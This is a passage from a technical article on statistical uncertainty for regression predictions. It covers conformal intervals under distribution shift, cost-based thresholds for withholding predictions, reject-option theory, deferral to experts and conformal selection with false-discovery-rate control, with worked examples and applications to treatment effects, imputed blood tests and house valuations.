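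A weighted conformal method did better by often returning an infinite interval, which amounts to giving no estimate. It does this when the new case carries more than 5 percent of the total weight, which happened for 98 percent of cases under extrapolation. That is mostly the right response, but on the concrete data the method still gave finite intervals for 3 percent of cases and covered only 67 percent of those. Under mild shift, with effective samples above 120, it almost always gave finite intervals and covered 94 to 97 percent of cases. Most of the infinite intervals there came from small effective samples rather than badly estimated weights, since using the exact weights slightly raised their share, from 26 to 28 percent of cases.

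A careless split can also make the held-out data differ from new inputs. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated the constant-width method on random rows of the engine data instead of whole engines, its coverage of new engines fell from 96 to 90 percent. Measurements from an engine the model has already seen are easier to predict than those from a new one.

A threshold can fail in the same way as an interval. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, study models that draw a box around an object described in words. They used labeled images to certify a threshold on an error score that should keep the error rate among accepted boxes below a target with 90 percent probability. When the new images came from the same source, the error rate exceeded the target in 1.2 to 7.1 percent of random splits, within the 10 percent that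 the guarantee allows. When the threshold was certified on RefCOCO images with an 8 percent target and applied to images from another collection, Objects365, the error rate exceeded the target in 68 and 78 percent of splits for two models and in 2 percent for a third.

Cui and colleagues call a box wrong if the area it shares with the correct box is less than half of the total area the two cover. This fits the definition of an error above tolerance: if D is one minus that ratio and ε is 0.5, then D > ε exactly when the box is wrong. But the errors are less like ordinary regression errors. On one test set, between 28 and 48 percent of each model's errors were boxes that barely touched the correct one, mostly because the model had picked another object, which is closer to choosing the wrong category than to being a few units off. The result is therefore good evidence that a certified threshold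 can fail on new data, but weaker evidence about how often this would happen with a dose or a temperature.

### Monitoring and refitting

Monitoring the inputs requires no labels and can start at once. If a classifier can tell new inputs from held-out ones, the inputs have shifted, and its odds can be used as the weights. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) adds a check on whether proposed weights are credible for the incoming cases before they are used for calibration. But no check on inputs can establish that their relation to the outcome is unchanged. In the winter sensor test, at most 1.6 percent of the new cases fell outside the old range on each measurement, yet the Gaussian process's intervals covered only 69 to 74 percent of cases each month from December to March. On held-out cases from before December, all four methods that Lawal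 and colleagues followed month by month had covered 93 to 97 percent. The drop came with the change of season, so there was no sign of it in the earlier months.

The analyst needs outcomes to detect a concept shift, and can track the occurrence ratio as they arrive. Suppose the model that gives every case an 18.1 percent chance of a miss is applied to 200 new cases, 90 percent of them like C. It predicts 36 misses, give or take 5, but about 58 occur, so 200 labels are plenty to detect the shift. Rare misses require more data. The analyst needs roughly 500 cases for a good chance of distinguishing a real risk of 4 percent from a stated risk of 2 percent. Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent weekly tests at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one.

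In some applications the outcome arrives almost immediately. Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, use a model that steers simulated robots and predicts the next state at every step. They average its recent prediction errors and compare the average with the 95th percentile of such averages on held-out data. When the average for a given length of history exceeds that threshold, the controller stops relying on that history. On one maze task, this cut the longest run of high errors to about an eighth of its length when the controller chose by expected reward alone. Gautam and colleagues don't claim a coverage guarantee for the threshold, because successive errors are correlated and the model's actions determine which states it reaches next.

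The refit depends on what changed. Covariate shift may require only new weights. Extrapolation requires labels from the new region, and concept shift makes some of the old labels misleading. For example, if the miss rate has risen from 5 to 20 percent, an estimate from 100 recent cases has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Adding 100 older cases would reduce the standard error but center the estimate on 12.5 percent instead of 20.

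Signed residuals can shorten the wait for enough new labels. If true values at inputs like A have all risen by 1.5, the average of 25 new residuals estimates that bias to within about 0.2, and adding the estimate to the predictions brings the risk back close to 4.6 percent. Counting misses in the same 25 cases would estimate the new rate of 30.9 percent with a standard error of 9 percentage points, and would not reveal the cause. If the developer instead retrains the regressor on the new cases, its errors on them become training residuals, so the error model needs another batch of fresh labels.

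## How are the scores used to accept, withhold or flag predictions?

The user can accept a prediction, flag it for checking, or withhold it and get the value some other way. Even with an up-to-date estimate of p(x), the best choice also depends on how much harm a miss would do, how much time or money the alternative takes, and whether the alternative is more accurate.

### Setting the alarm threshold from costs

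Suppose a miss costs 10 and withholding a prediction costs 1, whether or not it would have been a miss. Accepting the prediction at x has an expected cost of 10p(x), so withholding is cheaper when

10p(x) > 1, or p(x) > 10 percent

The alarm threshold γ is the cost of withholding divided by the cost of a miss. At ε = 2, accepting has an expected cost of 0.46 at input A, 3.09 at B and 3.17 at C. Withholding costs 1, so the user accepts the prediction at A and withholds those at B and C. For 100 cases of each kind, this policy has an expected cost of about 246, compared with 300 for withholding everything and 672 for accepting everything.

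If withholding carries a penalty only when the prediction was good, the user compares 10p(x) with 1 − p(x), and the threshold shifts slightly to 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

It shifts much more if the alternative can also miss. Suppose an expert knows the true average at every input but can't foresee the noise. The expert misses 4.6 percent of the time at A and B, and 31.7 percent of the time at C. Passing B to the expert gives an expected loss of 1 + 0.46 = 1.46, well below the 3.09 for accepting the regressor's prediction. Passing C gives 1 + 3.17 = 4.17, more than accepting it. The user should then withhold only B. In general, deferring to an expert lowers the expected loss when p(x) exceeds the expert's miss probability by more than γ. If the alternative is a direct measurement that removes the noise, withholding C lowers the expected loss too.

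### How wrong probabilities change the decision

An error in the stated probability matters only if it moves the probability across the threshold. A model that puts C at 60 percent instead of 31.7 leads to the same decision, but one that puts B at 5 percent leads the user to accept it, which raises the expected loss from 1 to 3.09.

Suppose an error model divides every true probability by four, giving 1.1 percent at A, 7.7 at B and 7.9 at C. Its AUROC matches that of the true probabilities, but a user with a threshold of 10 percent accepts everything, and the total cost is 672 instead of 246. If the model triples every probability instead, A rises to about 14 percent, the user withholds everything, and the total is 300. With these costs, understating the risk adds 426 to the total, while overstating it adds only 54.

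Recalibration would correct both models. The user could also choose a cutoff directly, without using the probabilities, by adding up the costs on held-out data for each candidate cutoff and keeping the one with the lowest total. If the costs change, the user then has to repeat the search, whereas a user with calibrated probabilities only has to recalculate γ.

### The reject option and biased predictions

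Much of the theory of withholding in regression uses squared error instead of a tolerance. In *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020) consider a predictor that can abstain. Its loss is the squared error when it predicts and a fixed penalty λ when it abstains. They prove that the best policy is to predict the true conditional mean and abstain wherever the conditional variance σ²(x) exceeds λ.

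With λ = 2, this policy withholds the prediction at C, where the variance is 4, but accepts the one at B, where the variance is 1. Yet the regressor's expected squared error at B is 3.25, because the bias adds 1.5² = 2.25. The theorem is still correct, because it applies when the regressor and the rule are optimized together. The best regressor has no bias anywhere, so its expected squared error equals the variance. A user whose regressor is already fixed should compare λ with b(x)² + σ²(x) instead.

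This also follows from a formula that Denis and colleagues derive for the excess loss over the best policy. Accepting a prediction that the best policy would also accept adds the squared bias, which is 2.25 at B. Withholding it adds |σ²(x) − λ|, which is 1. So withholding the prediction at B adds less loss than accepting it, even though the best policy would accept it.

In practice, the procedure may still withhold B, because Denis and colleagues estimate the variance from squared residuals, which include the bias. But they fit the regressor and the variance model to the same labeled sample, so the residuals may understate the bias.

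Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, extend the theory to predictors that return a whole distribution. The loss is now the CRPS, and the best policy abstains where the entropy of the true distribution F of Y exceeds a threshold. This entropy is the expected CRPS of a perfect forecast:

entropy = ∫ F(u)(1 − F(u)) du

For a Gaussian, the entropy is 0.56σ. It depends less on rare extremes than the variance does. Suppose an outcome is 0 in 99 percent of cases and 10 in the rest. Its variance is 0.99, about the same as at A, but its entropy is only 0.10, compared with 0.56 at A. A prediction at its mean misses by more than 2 in 1 percent of cases, compared with 4.6 percent at A, so here the entropy ranks by exceedance probability better than the variance does. The entropy still can't reveal the bias at B, because it describes Y and doesn't involve f. This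 doesn't matter when the user receives the distribution itself, because there is then no separate prediction to be biased.

| Score and cutoff | A | B | C | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability at ε = 2, above 10% | 4.6% | 30.9% | 31.7% | B and C |
| Conditional variance, above 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | C |
| Expected squared error, above 2 | 1 | 3.25 | 4 | B and C |
| CRPS entropy, above 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.13 | C |

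### Fixing the share of withheld cases

Denis and colleagues find λ hard to interpret and suggest fixing the share of withheld cases instead. To withhold 20 percent, the user calculates the score for a large set of inputs and sets the cutoff at the 80th percentile of those scores. This needs no labels, because the score depends only on x. With 10,000 unlabeled inputs, the share withheld in use will typically be within half a percentage point of the target, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

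The same method works for p(x), and it suits a team of reviewers with limited time, but it controls the workload, not the risk. If the reviewers can check only a third of the cases in the running example, they should check C, and the user has to accept B. The total cost is then 454, compared with 246 without the limit. If riskier inputs become more common and the user keeps updating the percentile, the workload will stay the same but the user will accept more bad predictions.

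### Withholding when the score itself is uncertain

A variance estimate from a handful of neighbors may be far too low. Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, therefore accept a prediction only if a statistical test shows that the variance is below λ. With k equally weighted neighbors and a 5 percent significance level, the estimated variance has to be below

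λ(1 − 1.645√(2/k))

For λ = 2, the limit is 1.34 with 50 neighbors and 0.53 with ten. An estimate of 1, the true variance at A, passes with 50 neighbors and fails with ten. With five or fewer neighbors, the user withholds the prediction whatever the estimate, which gives some protection where data is sparse.

Noskov and colleagues assume that rejecting a good prediction is safer than accepting a bad one. A user who has already built this preference into λ would count it twice. Raising the significance level to 50 percent removes the extra caution and restores the rule that only compares the estimate with λ.

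### Deferring to a human expert

Vasilyev and colleagues tested deferral with their estimates of conditional risk, the expected loss at a given input. They trained the regressor on its whole training set, then added the deferral rule. The user accepts a prediction if its estimated squared error is at most c and otherwise pays c for an expert's answer. If the loss were the exceedance indicator, this rule would be the cost-based threshold on p(x). A bound from earlier work limits the excess cost to the regressor's mean squared distance from the true conditional mean plus the average error of the risk estimates.

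The comparison covered eight datasets at four values of c, from 0.2 to 2. A neural network paired with a random forest that predicted its errors did at least as well as an earlier nearest-neighbor method in 30 of the 32 settings. It did at least as well as SelectiveNet, a network that learns prediction and abstention together, in 27.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because 12 of the settings barely test how well the forest ranked the errors. In all 12, which used the concrete, housing and Parkinson's disease data, the average cost equaled c, the cost of deferring every case. The network's average squared errors on these datasets were between 18 and 84, so there was little to gain from accepting its predictions when an expert cost at most 2.

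On the energy dataset with c = 1, a linear regressor with a linear error model had an average cost of 1.46, which is worse than deferring everything. Replacing the error model with a random forest reduced the cost to 0.85, which made the linear regressor usable. Replacing the regressor with a forest as well reduced the cost further, to 0.30, but that regressor's average squared error was only 0.32, so the user could have accepted nearly every prediction.

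### Why ordinary intervals can't certify a selection

A cost-based threshold works well only if the estimated probabilities are accurate. Some users would rather have a guarantee, for example that at most 10 percent of the accepted predictions are bad. Accepting every prediction whose 90 percent interval fits inside f(x) ± ε does not guarantee this, because the interval's coverage is an average over all cases and can be lower among the accepted ones.

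Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show that selecting drug candidates by their individual prediction sets can let through many inactive molecules. Only 3 percent of the molecules in their dataset were active against HIV. They selected each molecule whose 90 percent prediction set contained only the label "active", and about 80 percent of the selected molecules were inactive. Even with 99 percent sets, more than 35 percent were inactive.

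Among 1,000 molecules, about 30 were active, and 90 percent coverage allowed 100 wrong sets. With the type of set that Jin and Candès used, every wrong set gave an inactive molecule the label "active". The selection therefore contained about 100 inactive molecules and at most 30 active ones, so at least 77 percent of the selected molecules were inactive.

### Conformal selection, step by step

Jin and Candès instead control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of bad cases among those selected. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, apply their method to the outputs of large AI models, such as draft radiology reports. Doctors would use the selected reports, and human experts could evaluate the others. For a regressor, with a bad prediction defined as one with D > ε, the procedure is as follows:

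1. Split the held-out data in two, and train an error model on one part to give each input a risk score.
2. Calculate the risk scores of the n cases in the other part, the calibration set, and note which of those predictions were bad.
3. For each new case, count the bad calibration cases whose risk score is no higher than its own, add 1, and divide by n + 1. The result is the case's p-value.
4. Sort the p-values of the m new cases from smallest to largest. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m, where α is the target FDR, and accept the k cases with the smallest p-values.

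The p-value is small when very few bad calibration cases have risk scores as low as the new case's. If two of 99 calibration cases are bad and have scores at or below the new case's, the p-value is 3/100. The p-value is not the exceedance probability p(x), and the risk score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability.

Step 4 is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. With ten new cases and a target of 10 percent, the limits rise in steps of 0.01:

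| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Limit | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the user accepts the first five cases and withholds the rest. If the third and fourth p-values had both been 0.04, the third would be above its limit of 0.03, but the user would still accept the first five cases, because the cutoff depends only on the last p-value within its limit.

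The rationale for the limits is that, if a new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, the chance that it is bad and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. Accepting every case with a p-value up to 0.05 therefore lets in at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 bad cases on average, which is 10 percent of the five accepted. The full proof must also account for the cutoff depending on the data. Gui and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most α for any regressor and any risk score, provided the cases are exchangeable and no scores tie. The guarantee still holds with a poor score, but the user will accept fewer cases.

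### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the expected share of bad predictions among those accepted, not the risk of each one. Suppose A, B and C are equally common, the score ranks them correctly, and the target is 10 percent. With plenty of data and ties broken at random, the procedure accepts every A and about a quarter of the Bs, because the low risk at A keeps the average down to 10 percent. Each accepted B still has a 30.9 percent chance of missing. With the costs used earlier, accepting a B has an expected cost of 3.09, compared with 1 for withholding it.

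The share of bad predictions among those accepted in a particular batch can also be well above the target. If each of five accepted predictions independently has a 10 percent chance of being bad, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one is bad, which makes the share at least 20 percent. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds on the actual share. The bounds hold for all cutoffs at once, so a user can compare several selections before choosing one.

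If a batch has no accepted predictions, its share of bad predictions counts as zero. So if the procedure accepts predictions in only one batch out of five, half of the predictions accepted in those batches could be bad and the FDR would still be 10 percent.

The decision about each case also depends on the rest of the batch. The case with a p-value of 0.05 was acceptable because four others had smaller p-values. If the other nine had all been above 0.2, the same case would have needed a p-value of at most 0.01. But with a fixed threshold on p(x), the decision about one case doesn't depend on the others.

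The calibration set has to be large enough for the number of new cases. With 99 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. If there are 1,000 new cases and the target is 10 percent, the user can accept none of them unless at least 100 have p-values low enough to pass together.

### When the true error is never observed

All of this needs calibration cases with known errors. No such cases exist for a model that predicts treatment effects (the average difference a treatment makes for people with given characteristics). Each person either receives the treatment or doesn't, so nobody observes the difference.

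Lu, Chi and Zhang (2026), in *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions*, replace the missing error with an estimate. They combine models of the outcomes and of the probability of treatment into a stand-in effect for each person. If those models are right, its average at x equals the true effect. The squared difference between the prediction and this stand-in then has an expected value of

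(prediction error)² + V(x)

where V(x) is the variance of the stand-in. The variance can dominate. A prediction that is off by 0.5 where V = 4 gets an expected score of 4.25, while one that is off by 1.5 where V = 1 gets 3.25, so the better prediction looks worse. Lu and colleagues subtract part of the estimated variance. Subtracting 65 percent of it, as in their main simulation, changes the scores to 1.65 and 2.60 and restores the right order. They then train a model to predict the corrected error from x, and use its output as the risk score for conformal selection.

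In simulations, the corrected version accepted many more of the reliable predictions than the uncorrected version while keeping the FDR near or below the target. When the noise had heavy tails and some people were almost certain to receive the treatment, subtracting only 15 percent of the variance worked best. An extension to several treatments worked with three options, including no treatment, but with five options the FDR exceeded the target across a wide range of settings.

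The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the original one. For a finite sample, the FDR can exceed the target by up to m, the number of new cases, times the share of calibration cases that the stand-in puts on the wrong side of the tolerance. With 100 new cases and 1 percent of calibration cases misclassified, this allowance is 100 percentage points, so the bound places no limit on the FDR.

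Lu and colleagues also prove that the target holds in the limit of large samples, arguing that the wrong labels disappear. But subtracting the average noise doesn't remove the noise from one person's stand-in. With a tolerance of 1, Gaussian noise with V = 1, and full subtraction of a perfectly known variance, a prediction that is off by 1.5 still counts as reliable 46 percent of the time, and a perfect prediction counts as unreliable 16 percent of the time. More data wouldn't change either figure. The simulations therefore support the method better than the theorem does. They depend on knowing the true effects, so Lu and colleagues could not measure the FDR on real data from a job-training program.

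### Filling in missing blood tests

*SafeImpute* (He, Ai and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal selection to medical records. Its model estimates missing values of HbA1c, a blood test used to monitor diabetes, from other tests, earlier visits and similar patients. It releases an estimate only if the error is likely to be within a set tolerance. The risk score is higher when the estimate changes a lot as the model randomly drops links between related visits, and when a visit has few such links.

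They tested it by hiding known values in records from the Mayo Clinic and two public hospital databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The last row of the table follows from their other results.

| | Mayo Clinic | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, in percentage points of HbA1c | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Target share of bad estimates | 15% | 35% | 35% |
| Estimates released | 11.3% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
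| Bad among those released | 0% | 36.7% | 34.4% |
| Bad among all estimates | 38% | 43% | 45% |

All the estimates released on the Mayo Clinic data were good, but judging by the reported fractions, there were only about six of them out of 53. Six estimates chosen at random would have had about a 5 percent chance of all being good. On the larger databases, selection reduced the share of bad estimates by about 6 and 11 percentage points, and more than a third of the released values were still off by at least a full point. He and colleagues chose these loose targets because stricter ones could leave almost nothing to release.

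One of their comparisons raises doubts about the guarantee. When they removed the penalty for few links from the risk score, the share of bad estimates among those released on MIMIC-III rose to 63 percent, against the same target of 35 percent. In theory, a worse score should reduce the number of releases, not raise the FDR. Either the result was largely due to chance because few estimates were released, or the calibration and test cases weren't exchangeable. Exchangeability is even less certain in real use, because the hidden values came from visits where a doctor had ordered the test, while the values that are really missing come from visits where nobody did.

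### Confidence levels for house prices

House valuation is one routine use of these scores. The US mortgage company Freddie Mac gives each estimate from its Home Value Explorer a forecast standard deviation, expressed as a percentage of the estimated value. About 68 percent of sale prices should fall within one standard deviation of the estimate. According to Freddie Mac's *Disclosure of HVE Valuation Data Through the LPA Feedback Certificate*, lenders received the estimate, its standard deviation and a confidence level. Confidence was high for standard deviations up to 13 percent, medium up to 20 percent and low up to 40 percent. HouseCanary, a competitor, reports in *Home Value Explorer Alternatives* that Freddie Mac has since been closing the service to outside users.

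These levels are thresholds on the spread of the errors, so the risk they imply for a lender depends on the lender's tolerance. If errors are Gaussian and unbiased, an estimate at the edge of the high-confidence band has a 12 percent chance of being off by more than 20 percent and a 44 percent chance of being off by more than 10 percent. A lender with a tolerance of 20 percent and an alarm threshold of 10 percent would accept estimates with standard deviations up to 12.2 percent, which nearly matches the high-confidence band. With a tolerance of 10 percent, that limit would fall to 6.1 percent.
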